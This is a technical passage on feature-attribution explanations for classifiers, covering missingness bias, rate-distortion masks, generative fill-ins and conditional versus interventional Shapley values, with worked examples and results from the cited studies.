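The bias also affects explanations. Jain and colleagues computed LIME explanations for ResNet-50 with eight different fill-in colours and compared the highest-ranked patches for each of the 28 pairs of colours. The explanations agreed barely more than random ones. The researchers then removed the highest-ranked patches according to LIME explanations of ResNet-50 itself, of a second ResNet-50 trained from another random seed, and of the transformer, and according to a random ranking. All four rankings changed ResNet-50's predictions at about the same rate. The transformer's predictions changed fastest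 when patches were removed according to its own explanation, and second fastest with the explanation of a transformer trained from another seed. On ResNet-50, optimised masks did no better than LIME and were also indistinguishable from random masks in a removal test.

This comparison changes both the architecture and the way of removing patches. When Jain and colleagues also blacked out patches for the transformer, it still showed far less bias than ResNet-50, though more than when they dropped tokens. Much of the advantage therefore comes from this transformer, not from the absence of a fill-in. Convolution isn't the only cause of the bias either. After the researchers retrained ResNet-50 on images with half of the patches blacked out, its own explanation stood out from the other three. Black squares evidently do less harm once a network has been trained on them.

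The claim in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) that discarding tokens causes no missingness bias is too strong as a general rule. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) tested medical models and found that built-in ways of handling missing parts did not reliably remove the bias. On two of their three tabular medical datasets, a decision-tree model showed more bias when it used its own support for missing values than when they filled the gaps with averages. In another example, a vision transformer labelled a brain scan "tumor" but switched to "healthy" when they covered irrelevant regions with black patches and left the tumour visible.

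To measure the bias, Sridhar and colleagues compare how often the model predicts each class on damaged inputs, $q_c$, with how often it does so on intact ones, $p_c$:

$$\text{bias} = \sum_c q_c \log \frac{q_c}{p_c}.$$

If a classifier returns "tumour" for half of the intact scans and a tenth of the damaged ones, the bias is $0.1\log(0.1/0.5) + 0.9\log(0.9/0.5)$, or about 0.37. If the two sets of frequencies are equal, the bias is zero, even if the labels of many individual scans have changed. A shift is not always an error, because a good classifier should return "healthy" more often when random patches cover the tumour. Sridhar and colleagues partly answer this concern by showing that the shift persists when they spare the central patches, which are the most likely to contain a tumour.

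They also found that a simple repair often works. They leave the model unchanged and pass its class scores $u$ through a linear correction $Wu + b$, fitted so that the corrected prediction for a damaged input matches the original prediction for the intact one. With two classes the correction has only six parameters, yet it often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining did. The model's scores must therefore often have retained the information needed for the right label, even when the label itself was wrong. However, LIME or SHAP then explains the corrected model. This is harmless if the hospital also uses that model for its diagnoses, as Sridhar and colleagues intend, and they report that the correction does not reduce accuracy. If the hospital keeps using the original, the explanation describes a different model from the one making the diagnoses.

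### The smallest set that is enough

The choice of fill-in matters just as much when an explanation takes the form of a set of relevant parts. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, start from a simple idea: a set of parts is relevant if the model's output hardly changes when everything outside the set is random. To test a set $S$, they draw a fill-in $n$ from some distribution and build an input $z$ that equals $x$ on $S$ and $n$ everywhere else. The *distortion* of $S$ is half the expected squared change in the output:

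$$D(S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - f(z))^2\big].$$

The factor of one half is a convention. If $f$ returns either 0 or 1, the squared change is 1 whenever the label flips, so $D(S)$ is half the probability of a flip. A distortion of 0.05 then means the label stays the same in 90 per cent of the draws.

Keeping the whole input always gives zero distortion, but it explains nothing. The explanation should therefore be the smallest set whose distortion stays below a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and its size is

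$$R(\varepsilon) = \min\{\,|S| : D(S) \le \varepsilon\,\}.$$

The name *rate-distortion explanation* comes from the theory of lossy compression, where an engineer accepts some error in a stored photograph in exchange for a smaller file. In the explanation, the set of kept parts of the input corresponds to the file.

Macdonald and colleagues split the distortion into two terms:

$$D(S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(z)]\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}[f(z)].$$

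A set is adequate only if the output is right on average and varies little from one fill-in to the next. The value functions given above measure only the average. If the right score is 0.5 and the score varies between 0.2 and 0.8 across fill-ins but averages 0.5, the set is perfect as measured by a value function, but not as measured by $D$.

Finding the smallest adequate set is computationally hard. Even checking one set means averaging over all the ways to fill in the rest, and an image with $d$ pixels has $2^d$ sets to check. For networks with binary inputs and uniform random fill-ins, Macdonald and colleagues show that deciding whether an adequate set of a given size exists is $\mathsf{NP^{PP}}$-complete. Roughly, this means that checking a guessed solution requires solving a hard counting problem. Approximation does not help much. Keeping all $d$ inputs gives a set at most $d$ times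 too large, and unless $\mathsf{P} = \mathsf{NP}$, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ for any fixed $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

The proof builds a network that encodes a logical puzzle. The network returns 1 if its first group of inputs solves the puzzle or if a long row of switches is entirely on, and the input to explain has everything on. If the puzzle has a solution, keeping the few inputs that represent it makes the output almost certainly 1. The construction repeats each input often enough that the random ones nearly always cancel to 0. If the puzzle has no solution, the explanation must keep nearly the whole row of switches. An algorithm that reliably found fairly short explanations could therefore be used to tell which puzzles have solutions, and that problem is known to be hard. This is a worst-case result, so nobody can promise to find the smallest set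 for every network, but an ordinary classifier of photographs may contain no such puzzle.

Macdonald and colleagues therefore relax the problem to a search for a mask, whose weights $s_i$ between 0 and 1 blend the input with the fill-in. The sum of the weights, $\lVert s\rVert_1$, replaces the number of kept parts, and the search becomes

$$\min_{s \in [0,1]^d}\; D(s) + \lambda \lVert s \rVert_1 .$$

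Here $\lambda$ is the penalty for keeping a part, as in the more general objective of Kolek and colleagues. *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* (Kutyniok, 2022) also gives a version without this penalty, which fixes the number of parts kept and minimises the distortion. Gradient descent can handle the relaxed problem, but the mask it finds may not be the best one.

The relaxation also creates a new kind of off-distribution input, because a pixel with weight 0.5 is half photograph and half noise. Kolek and colleagues offer two ways to avoid this. One treats each weight as the probability of keeping that part, so the model receives only parts that are fully kept or fully replaced. The other, matching pursuit, starts with no parts kept and repeatedly adds the one that lowers the distortion most, which is practical only when there are few parts or the set to keep is very small.

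The masks of Macdonald and colleagues highlighted an area at the top of a handwritten six that distinguishes it from a zero or an eight. Where that area is blank, filling it with black changes nothing, so a black fill-in could not have revealed its importance. The researchers also restored pixels to a random image in order of relevance, and their masks reduced the distortion fastest when only a few pixels had been restored. This is encouraging, but the test favours their masks because it measures nearly the same quantity that the masks were chosen to minimise.

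### Three pixels that always agree

A small example shows how much depends on the values that replace the removed parts of an input. An image has three pixels, which are either all on or all off, with equal probability. The model $f$ returns 1 if at least two pixels are on and 0 otherwise. The input $x$ has all three on, so $f(x) = 1$. The explanation keeps only pixel 1.

With black, the other two pixels are off. The majority is 0 every time, so $D = \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 0.5$.

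If the two pixels are replaced with pieces of another image, both come from the same randomly chosen image, so they are either both on or both off. The output is wrong half the time, and $D = \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 = 0.25$.

With independent noise, each of the two pixels is on with probability one half. The majority fails only if both are off, which happens a quarter of the time, so $D = \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14 = 0.125$.

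Under the conditional data distribution, the other two pixels must be on because pixel 1 is on. The output is then always right, so $D = 0$.

The table extends the calculation to other numbers of kept pixels.

| Fill-in | None kept | One kept | Two kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pieces of another image | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Independent noise | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Conditional data distribution | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

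If the explanation must leave the output unchanged, one pixel is enough only when the removed pixels are filled in from the conditional data distribution. The other fill-ins require two. Any of the three pixels would work equally well, so the method has to pick one arbitrarily, as with the two zebras.

If all three pixels of $x$ are off, filling the image with black reproduces it exactly, so the distortion is zero even when no pixels are kept. Black therefore also makes "on" appear to need two pixels of evidence and "off" none, although the model treats them symmetrically. The other three fill-ins give the same numbers for both images.

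The penalty $\lambda$ per pixel can also change the answer. Under independent noise, the total loss is $0.25$ for no pixels, $0.125 + \lambda$ for one and $2\lambda$ for two. Two pixels give the lowest loss if $\lambda$ is below $0.125$, and no pixels give the lowest loss if it is above. One pixel never has a lower loss than both alternatives, but it would be the right answer with a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.15$ instead of a penalty.

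### The model or the data

The statement "one pixel suffices" is true for the majority model because of the data. One vote out of three does not decide a majority, but under the conditional data distribution $z$ is always all on or all off, so the calculation uses the model's output for only those two images. Any other model with the same two outputs gets the same explanation, including one that reads only pixel 1. The method would accept pixel 2 as a sufficient explanation for that model, although the model never reads it.

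Replacing the removed pixels with independent noise distinguishes the two models. For the model that reads only pixel 1, the distortion is zero when pixel 1 is kept and 0.25 when pixel 2 is kept. For the majority model, it is 0.125 in both cases. Three on-off pixels allow eight images, but only two occur in the data. Models that agree on those two can still differ on the other six, which gives $2^6 = 64$ different models that fit the data equally well. Someone who can only run the model and read its output cannot tell these 64 apart without using unrealistic inputs.

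Kolek and colleagues would accept this, because they want to explain how a model behaves on realistic data. For that purpose, "one pixel suffices" is accurate and useful, since anyone who knows that pixel 1 is on can predict the output without looking at the others. The explanation is also faithful by Dasgupta and colleagues' definition. For a model that returns 0 or 1, the distortion under the conditional data distribution is $\tfrac12(1 - m^s)$, where $m^s$ is their sufficiency score, so zero distortion means perfect sufficiency.

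The same explanation does not help an engineer who wants to know what happens if the camera develops a fault. Suppose pixels 2 and 3 go dead while the scene is on. The majority model's output drops to 0, while the model that reads only pixel 1 still returns 1. The resulting image was off-distribution when the engineer asked for the explanation, but the faulty camera now produces it every day. Filling in the removed pixels with noise would have shown her that pixel 1 alone cannot guarantee the majority model's output.

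The noise is informative here partly because the example's simple model follows one rule on all eight images, so the unrealistic images reveal the same rule that produced the original output. A trained network may not treat realistic and unrealistic images the same way. When ResNet-50 labels a blacked-out flatworm a crossword puzzle, the label shows how the network reacts to black squares, which matters to an engineer who expects damaged images, but it reveals very little about why the network labeled the intact photograph "flatworm".

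So the conditional answer describes the model and the data together, and the reader cannot separate the two from the explanation alone. The lender's model, for example, rejects applicants by district. If someone keeps only an applicant's low income and draws her district from the data distribution conditional on that income, the draw will usually be a rejected district, and the model will still refuse her. The method would then report that her low income is nearly enough to explain the refusal, although the model does not use income.

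## Filling in removed parts from the conditional data distribution

To fill in an applicant's missing district realistically, someone could look up past applicants with the same income and draw from their districts. This doesn't work for photographs, because no two have the same grass and sky pixel for pixel. To fill in images realistically, researchers therefore have to estimate the conditional data distribution with a second model. Their explanations then depend on that model as well as on the one they are explaining.

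### Drawing the fill-ins

Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, estimate how a classifier's output changes when a small patch is unknown. Their method, prediction difference analysis, slides a window of 10 by 10 pixels across the photograph. At each position, the program draws ten replacements for the window from a multivariate normal distribution, conditional on a border two pixels wide. It runs the classifier on each version and averages the class probabilities. If $p$ is the original probability of the class and $\bar p$ is this average, the window's score is

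$$\log_2\frac{p}{1-p} - \log_2\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}.$$

When the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the odds fall from 9:1 to 1:1 and the window scores about 3.2. A negative score means the class is more probable without the patch. Each pixel gets the average score of all the windows that covered it.

A pixel scores highly under this method only if the class probability depends on it and its neighbours do not predict it. Zintgraf and colleagues regard the second condition as an advantage, because predictable pixels are redundant. But a classifier may use a redundant pixel, so a low score doesn't show that the pixel played no part in the computation.

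The method is also slow, taking an average of 20 minutes per image for the fastest of three networks and 70 for the slowest. *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results* (2018) adds that a distribution conditional only on the immediate surroundings ignores the rest of the image. For example, a two-pixel border may be enough to continue some stripes, but not to tell whether they belong to a zebra or a deckchair.

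*Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) fills the gaps with a generative network that uses the whole remaining photograph. Its method, FIDO, also searches for a mask instead of scoring patches one by one. It gives every pixel a probability of being kept, starting at one half. In each round, the program draws a batch of masks, the generator fills the holes, and the classifier scores the results. The program then adjusts the probabilities to raise the class score while keeping as few pixels as possible. The final probabilities form the map, which takes about a minute to compute on one graphics processor. FIDO's objective is similar to that of the rate-distortion explanation, except that it rewards a high score rather than an unchanged one.

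Heiß and colleagues trained their own generator for rate-distortion explanations. It takes an incomplete input and random noise, and fills in the missing parts. A second network, the critic, learns to distinguish completed inputs from real ones, while the generator learns to make them harder to distinguish. Because the kept parts don't change, the researchers treat each completed input as a draw from the conditional data distribution.

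This holds only if the training succeeds. Their generator for sound recordings did not fully converge, although they found its output satisfactory. The fill-ins must be realistic and also occur with the right frequencies. Suppose a gap in a savannah photograph would contain grass 70% of the time and a second zebra 30% of the time, and the model returns 1 for the zebra and 0 for the grass. The correct average is 0.3, but a generator that always paints grass would give an average of 0, even though every photograph looks convincing.

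### Learning the average without fill-ins

*Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) offers two ways to estimate the value function behind conditional Shapley values. The first learns to generate values for the removed parts. An encoder compresses complete inputs into short codes, and a decoder turns the codes back into inputs. A second encoder receives only the kept parts $x_S$ and learns which codes the complete input might have had. The method samples many of these codes, decodes each one to fill in the removed parts, runs the model on the filled-in inputs and averages the outputs.

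The second estimator needs no fill-ins at all. A new network $g$ receives an input in which a marker value that never occurs in the data replaces the removed parts. It learns to predict the model's output for the complete input by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\big[(f(x) - g(x_S))^2\big].$$

Many complete inputs can share the same kept parts and still have different outputs. The prediction that minimizes the mean squared error over those outputs is their mean, $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. If the model returns 1 for three of four matching inputs and 0 for the fourth, the best prediction is 0.75. During this training, $f$ runs only on intact inputs from the data, so its behaviour on unrealistic inputs doesn't affect the result.

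Frye and colleagues compared both estimators with the usual practice of splicing in pieces of other inputs. The table gives each method's average squared error in predicting the model's full output from the kept parts. Lower is better, but the error cannot reach zero because the kept parts do not fully determine the output.

| Data | Pieces of other inputs | Learned fill-ins | Learned averages |
|---|---|---|---|
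| Drug use (10 yes-or-no features) | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone measurements | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

For the drug data, Frye and colleagues could calculate the true conditional frequencies directly from the records, and these gave an error of 0.0436. The learned averages had an error very close to that. They were also more stable across repeated training and needed about a tenth as many runs of the model.

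The table measures only how well each method estimates the conditional value function. Interventional Shapley values are deliberately defined with a different value function, so their high errors in the first column do not show that they are false.

The learned averages have two practical drawbacks. A user has to train a new $g$ for every model, whereas one generator works for all models trained on the same data. Errors in $g$ are also harder to spot, because a person can see when a generator has filled gaps in a zebra with bricks but can't tell by looking at an average that it is wrong.

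### Better inpainters

In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) used DeepFill, a generative inpainter, in three existing explanation methods, including occlusion and LIME. To test how well DeepFill removes an object, they cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs, filled the hole in four ways, and counted how often a classifier still named the right species.

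| Bird region | Correctly classified |
|---|---|
| Intact | 92.3% |
| Blurred | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainted | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Agarwal and Nguyen write that blurred or greyed-out objects remain three times as recognisable as inpainted ones. Their figures support this for blur, but the ratio for grey is only 1.5. Noise removed the most evidence, although it looks nothing like a photograph. A fill-in can therefore remove an object thoroughly without being realistic.

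A realistic fill-in may also fail to remove the object. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) combines LIME with a newer inpainter, LaMa, in a method called LILI. It measures realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares a network's internal activations on a set of altered images with its activations on real images. A lower score means the two sets are more alike. LaMa scored 6.7 and LIME's patches of plain colour scored 30.5. DeepFill, an older inpainter that people had used to make LIME more realistic, did worse than plain colour, at 56.5.

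The distance compares whole collections of images, so it doesn't measure whether a particular fill-in is likely given its surroundings. An inpainter that restored every removed object would get a perfect score of zero, but explanations based on that inpainter would mark no part of the image as important.

LIME takes nearly three times as long with LaMa. Plain LIME took 4.4 seconds per explanation, compared with about 9 seconds with DeepFill and about 12 with LaMa. LaMa also returns only one fill-in for each mask, so LILI does not average over the conditional distribution as the value function requires.

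Diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, produce even better images. Lindl and colleagues decided against them because LIME typically needs 1,000 altered images per explanation. Researchers have used them when fewer altered images are enough. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) uses the diffusion model Stable Diffusion to replace objects or backgrounds in drone images, and *IBO* (2024) uses inpainting to test explanations of tissue images. Lindl and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Tritscher and colleagues that used a diffusion model to compute Shapley values for anomalies in tables.

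*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) also fills gaps with Stable Diffusion, but to test maps that other methods have produced. It removes the patches that a map ranks highest and fills them in to show the class that the classifier ranked second. The fill-in depends on that class as well as on the kept parts, so it doesn't follow the conditional data distribution. If the second class for a photograph of a zebra is horse, for example, the fill-in should show parts of a horse, which the gap would seldom contain in real data. The method can test whether the removed patches decide between the two classes, but it would not give the conditional value function.

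### More faithful or only tidier

Researchers often judge the new maps by eye. Zintgraf and colleagues found that conditional fill-ins concentrate the map around the object more than patches from other photographs do. In Frye and colleagues' maps of handwritten digits, conditional Shapley values show the strokes clearly, while interventional ones blur them into their surroundings. Both observations concern how plausible the maps look, but the tidier map would be the less faithful one if the network responded to scattered pixels.

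Chang and colleagues measured more. They ran FIDO with six fill-ins on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The localisation error is the share of photographs in which a box around the highlighted pixels does not match a box that a person drew around the object. The saliency metric also starts from the box around the highlighted pixels. The program crops the photograph to this box, enlarges the crop and runs the classifier on it. If the box takes up a share $a$ of the image and the class gets probability $p$, the score is

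$$\log\max(a,\,0.05) - \log p,$$

so a small box that the classifier still recognises scores low, which is good.

| Fill-in | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random colours | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of nearby pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| Variational autoencoder | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| Adversarially trained generator | 57.0% | −0.021 |

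The strongest generator gave the best saliency metric score but the worst localisation. Chang and colleagues explain that their maps mark only a few decisive pixels, while the hand-drawn boxes enclose the whole object. Their explanation is reasonable, and a poor match with a human-drawn box is not evidence of unfaithfulness. But the saliency metric is also a weak test. It favours compact maps and uses only the outer limits of the highlighted region, so it does not measure whether the right pixels inside the box are bright. A box over the middle half of every photograph, regardless of content, scores 0.414, better than FIDO with any fill-in except the strongest generator.

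LILI's advantage on this metric is small. On 100 photographs, its best setting averaged −1.82, compared with −1.63 for LIME, which corresponds to a box about 17 per cent smaller at the same class probability. Lindl and colleagues take the best of several boxes per image, so their scores are not comparable with those in the table. Scores varied far more between photographs than between the two methods, and LILI's best setting was one of four they tried on the same images. When they repeated each explanation ten times with different random masks, LIME's ranking of the top patches was slightly more consistent than LILI's and much more consistent than the ranking obtained with DeepFill.

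Chang and colleagues also ran a deletion test, in which FIDO with the strongest generator needed to replace the fewest pixels to lower the class score. The researchers acknowledge that this version had an advantage, because the same generator filled the gaps in the test. However, the versions that used the autoencoder or the average of nearby pixels also beat those with fixed fill-ins. This is the best evidence in these comparisons that the maps became more faithful, at least to the classifier's behaviour on realistic images.

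A fairer comparison would not depend on the fill-in used in the test. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) propose a way to separate the comparison from the fill-in, and report that it ranks explanation methods consistently under 40 different fill-ins.

### When the generator puts the object back

Lindl and colleagues give an example in which LIME removed a region containing three rose hips but left their thin edges. LaMa used these edges to paint the rose hips back in. The classifier's confidence therefore stayed high, and the region seemed unimportant. They fixed this by widening every removed region by a few pixels, which led LaMa to paint leaves instead.

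The conditional data distribution requires this reconstruction, although they call it unintended. When the red edges of a rose hip surround the gap, the gap almost certainly contains the rest of it. A worse inpainter that painted leaves would have come closer to what they wanted. Widening the region changes which pixels count as removed, rather than correcting an error in the fill-in. LIME then attributes the whole effect to the original region, although some of the evidence was in the margin. An eight-pixel margin removed the rose hips, but LILI scored worse on average with it than with no margin.

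A better generator gives predictable pixels even lower importance scores, as Zintgraf and colleagues expected. Suppose a classifier recognises zebras only by their heads. Covering the head in a photograph with a grey patch lowers the classifier's score from 1 to 0. If a generator fills the gap instead, and paints a zebra's head in 95 per cent of its fill-ins, the average score falls only to 0.95. The head then gets an importance score of 0.05, even though the classifier relies on it entirely. The problem is worst for methods that remove one small patch at a time. Shapley values suffer less because in some orders the head is added before the body, so the generator has no body from which to predict the head.

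Generators also make mistakes. FIDO keeps a few pixels and fills in everything else, so the generator often has to generate a whole background from part of an object. When Agarwal and Nguyen tried this with DeepFill, the same generator that Chang and colleagues used, it painted feathers and beaks into the background. They instead search for the smallest region whose replacement destroys the prediction, so the generator has the easier task of extending a background. Chang and colleagues had also tried this goal but rejected it because its maps contained more artefacts. They suspect that the goal is too easy to reach, since a change to the image can destroy the prediction by raising the probability of any of the other 999 classes.

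Chang and colleagues state that the quality of the generator limits that of their explanations. For a value function the limit is exact. If the model's output lies between 0 and 1, and the generator's distribution is $q$ where the true conditional distribution is $p$, then

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_q[f] - \mathbb{E}_p[f]\big| \le \sup_A |q(A) - p(A)|,$$

where $A$ ranges over everything the fill-in might contain. A generator that paints a second zebra in 40 per cent of cases when 10 per cent would be right can put the value off by 0.3. A Shapley value averages differences between two such values, so its error can be twice as large.

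Nobody can compute this bound for photographs, because $p$ is unknown. Frye and colleagues' squared error can be measured, but it is an average over the data, so it can be small even when the error on rare inputs is large. If the squared error is 0.5 on a kind of input that makes up 1% of the data, that kind adds only 0.005 to the average. Rare inputs are often the ones people want explained, such as a scan of a rare disease. Stable Diffusion cannot generate some of the finer classes in ImageNet. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric* sensibly leaves those classes out of its test, but this means we can learn little about them from its results.

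### The data's distribution or the model's

Even a perfect generator would leave open whether the data's distribution is the right one to use. Frye and colleagues show what happens when a model becomes so good that its output equals the true probability of the label $y$. The conditional value function is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\big] = p(y \mid x_S),$$

and nothing in it refers to the model any more. They checked this on the drug data with a model that predicted whether someone had taken LSD. They retrained it on every subset of the ten features, 1,024 times in all, and measured how much each feature improved the accuracy. The result agreed with the conditional Shapley values of the single original model. For a good model, these values evidently show which features carry information about the label.

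*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar et al., 2023) argues that faithfulness should be judged against the distribution the model has learned rather than the data distribution. The paper studies counterfactual explanations, in which the altered input must receive a chosen label $y$. It calls an altered input plausible if it could come from $p(x \mid y)$, the distribution of real inputs with that label, and faithful if it could come from $p_\theta(x \mid y)$, the model's learned distribution of inputs with that label, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters.

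In an example from Altmeyer and colleagues, three methods each changed a handwritten nine so that a classifier classified it as a seven with high confidence. One result was almost indistinguishable from the original nine, another looked distorted, and the third looked more like a real seven. The third method, REVISE, searches among images that an autoencoder can produce, so part of the result comes from the autoencoder. Altmeyer and colleagues object that such an explanation may look right while misrepresenting the classifier. The same objection applies to filling in removed parts with a generative model.

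To sample from $p_\theta(x \mid y)$, they start with a random input and repeatedly move it in the direction that raises the model's score for $y$, adding a little noise at each step. An explanation's unfaithfulness is its average distance from these samples, and its implausibility is its average distance from real inputs labelled $y$. Their method, ECCCo, favours inputs for which the model's score is high and its uncertainty is low. The table shows results on Californian housing data for ordinary networks and for networks also trained to generate realistic inputs.

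| Networks | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Ordinary | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| Also trained to generate | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Also trained to generate | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |

With the ordinary networks, REVISE gives much more realistic explanations than ECCCo, but they are somewhat further from what the networks have learned. With the other networks, the two methods give nearly the same results. The choice between the model's distribution and the data's therefore matters less when the model has learned the data well. The test favours ECCCo, because ECCCo's search uses the same model scores that generate the samples. On handwritten digits, the unfaithfulness scores hardly differed between methods (from 0.243 to 0.248 for one network), so the measure may not suit images.

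Another problem is that a classifier's predictions do not determine its learned distribution. A classifier turns its raw scores $s_y(x)$ into probabilities by comparing them, so adding the same amount $h(x)$ to every class's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. But Altmeyer and colleagues take $p_\theta(x \mid y)$ to be proportional to $e^{s_y(x)}$, which the addition changes to $e^{s_y(x) + h(x)}$. Two classifiers can therefore make the same predictions on every input and still have different learned distributions. An engineer who wants to know how the network represents a seven may accept this, but a loan applicant has no reason to care about differences inside the network that do not affect its predictions.

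When the question is how a model behaves in use, it is better to fill in removed parts from the conditional data distribution, because the model will receive inputs like these. The user then needs to know which generator produced the fill-ins, since a different one could change the explanation even if the model stayed the same.

### Gradients that point away from realistic images

Gradient maps have a similar problem, even though they don't remove any part of the input. A gradient describes how the output responds to small changes in every direction, including changes that make a realistic input unrealistic.

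Suppose a model's two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are always equal in the data. The functions $x_1$, $x_2$ and $10x_1 - 9x_2$ then return the same output on every realistic input, but their gradients are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(10,-9)$. Any realistic change changes both inputs by the same amount. If we keep only the component of each gradient in that direction, all three become $(0.5,\,0.5)$.

The same holds in general. Frye and colleagues describe realistic data as inputs that satisfy constraints of the form $\Psi(x) = 0$, such as $x_1 - x_2 = 0$ here. Adding $c\Psi$ to a model does not change its outputs on the data, but it adds $c\nabla\Psi$ to the gradient, which points directly away from the realistic inputs. Training on the data alone does not determine the size of that component, which may account for some of the noise in gradient maps. They cite Anders and colleagues (2020) for a general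 treatment of the problem in gradient methods.

Removing the component has the same drawbacks as filling in from the conditional data distribution. Someone has to estimate which directions are realistic, for example by making small changes to an autoencoder's code and decoding the result, so the autoencoder's errors affect the map. All models that give the same outputs on the data also get the same map. For the third function, raising $x_1$ alone by 0.1 raises the output by 1, but the corrected gradient doesn't show this. That matters only if the two inputs can stop varying together in use, as with the faulty camera, or if someone tampers with them. The nine that a classifier labeled a seven with high confidence still looked like a nine, so a map limited to realistic changes would probably leave out most of what caused the misclassification.

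## Whether a feature the model never uses can deserve credit

An explanation method that evaluates models only on realistic inputs must explain two models the same way if their outputs match on those inputs. If two columns of a table always match, and one model uses only the first while an otherwise identical model uses only the second, the method can't give all the credit to the used column in both cases. Researchers have debated this mostly for Shapley values, where the choice of value function determines how much credit an unused feature gets.

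For a set $N$ of $n$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The bracketed term is the change in the value function $v$ when feature $i$ becomes known. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The dispute is over which $v$ to use. The interventional value function draws values for the removed features from any row of the data, while the conditional one draws them only from rows that match the known features.

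### Two features that usually agree

Suppose the lender records two features for each applicant. $x_1$ is 1 if she lives in a district the lender avoids, and $x_2$ is 1 if she has a low income. Each feature is 1 for half of all applicants, and the two are equal for 90 per cent of them. The model uses only the district, so $f(x) = x_1$, where an output of 1 means refusal. An applicant with the input $(1,1)$ gets an output of 1. This is 0.5 above the average output, so there is 0.5 to divide between the two features.

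The two value functions differ only when income is known and district is not. The interventional version draws her district from all applicants, half of whom live in an avoided district, while the conditional version draws it from applicants with low incomes, 90 per cent of whom live in one.

| | Interventional | Conditional, 90% agreement | Conditional, 100% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
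| Only district known | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only income known | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Both known | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of district** | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| **Shapley value of income** | 0 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

With two features, each comes first in one order and second in the other. At 90 per cent agreement, the conditional version therefore gives income a credit of $\tfrac12(0.9-0.5) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0.2$, although the model never uses it.

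If the features always agree, a second model $g(x) = x_2$, which refuses people based on income, makes the same decision as $f$ about every possible applicant. Conditional values give each feature 0.25 in both models. Interventional values give 0.5 to district in $f$ and 0.5 to income in $g$. Conditional values therefore give the same explanation for the same behaviour, while interventional values show which feature each model uses, and no value function can do both here.

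People who use SHAP may not know whether they are getting conditional or interventional values. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in 2017 with the conditional value function. But Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that KernelSHAP, the version for arbitrary models, assumes that features are independent and so in effect computes interventional values. According to *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022), TreeSHAP, the version for decision trees, also computes interventional values. TreeSHAP has another mode that uses the paths of the training data through the trees, but Frye and colleagues found that its results still roughly followed the interventional ones. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls conditional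 values standard and leaves interventional values aside.

### What the dummy axiom applies to

Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that satisfies a short list of axioms. One of these, the dummy axiom, gives zero to a player who adds nothing to any team, meaning that $v(S\cup\{i\}) = v(S)$ for every $S$. Income is not a dummy in this sense under the conditional value function, because knowing it raises the value from 0.5 to 0.9. Conditional Shapley values therefore satisfy the axiom that Shapley stated.

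Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, restate the axiom for the model, requiring that a feature on which $f$ does not depend get zero credit, as in the axioms for Integrated Gradients. Interventional values meet this requirement, but conditional values don't. They worry about fairness audits. A firm may have to ensure that a certain feature plays no role in its model and may have done so, yet an auditor who sees a conditional value of 0.2 for that feature would conclude that the model uses it.

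They found the problem in a very simple model, a linear one fitted to ten measurements of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the measurements, but conditional values gave credit to the other seven as well.

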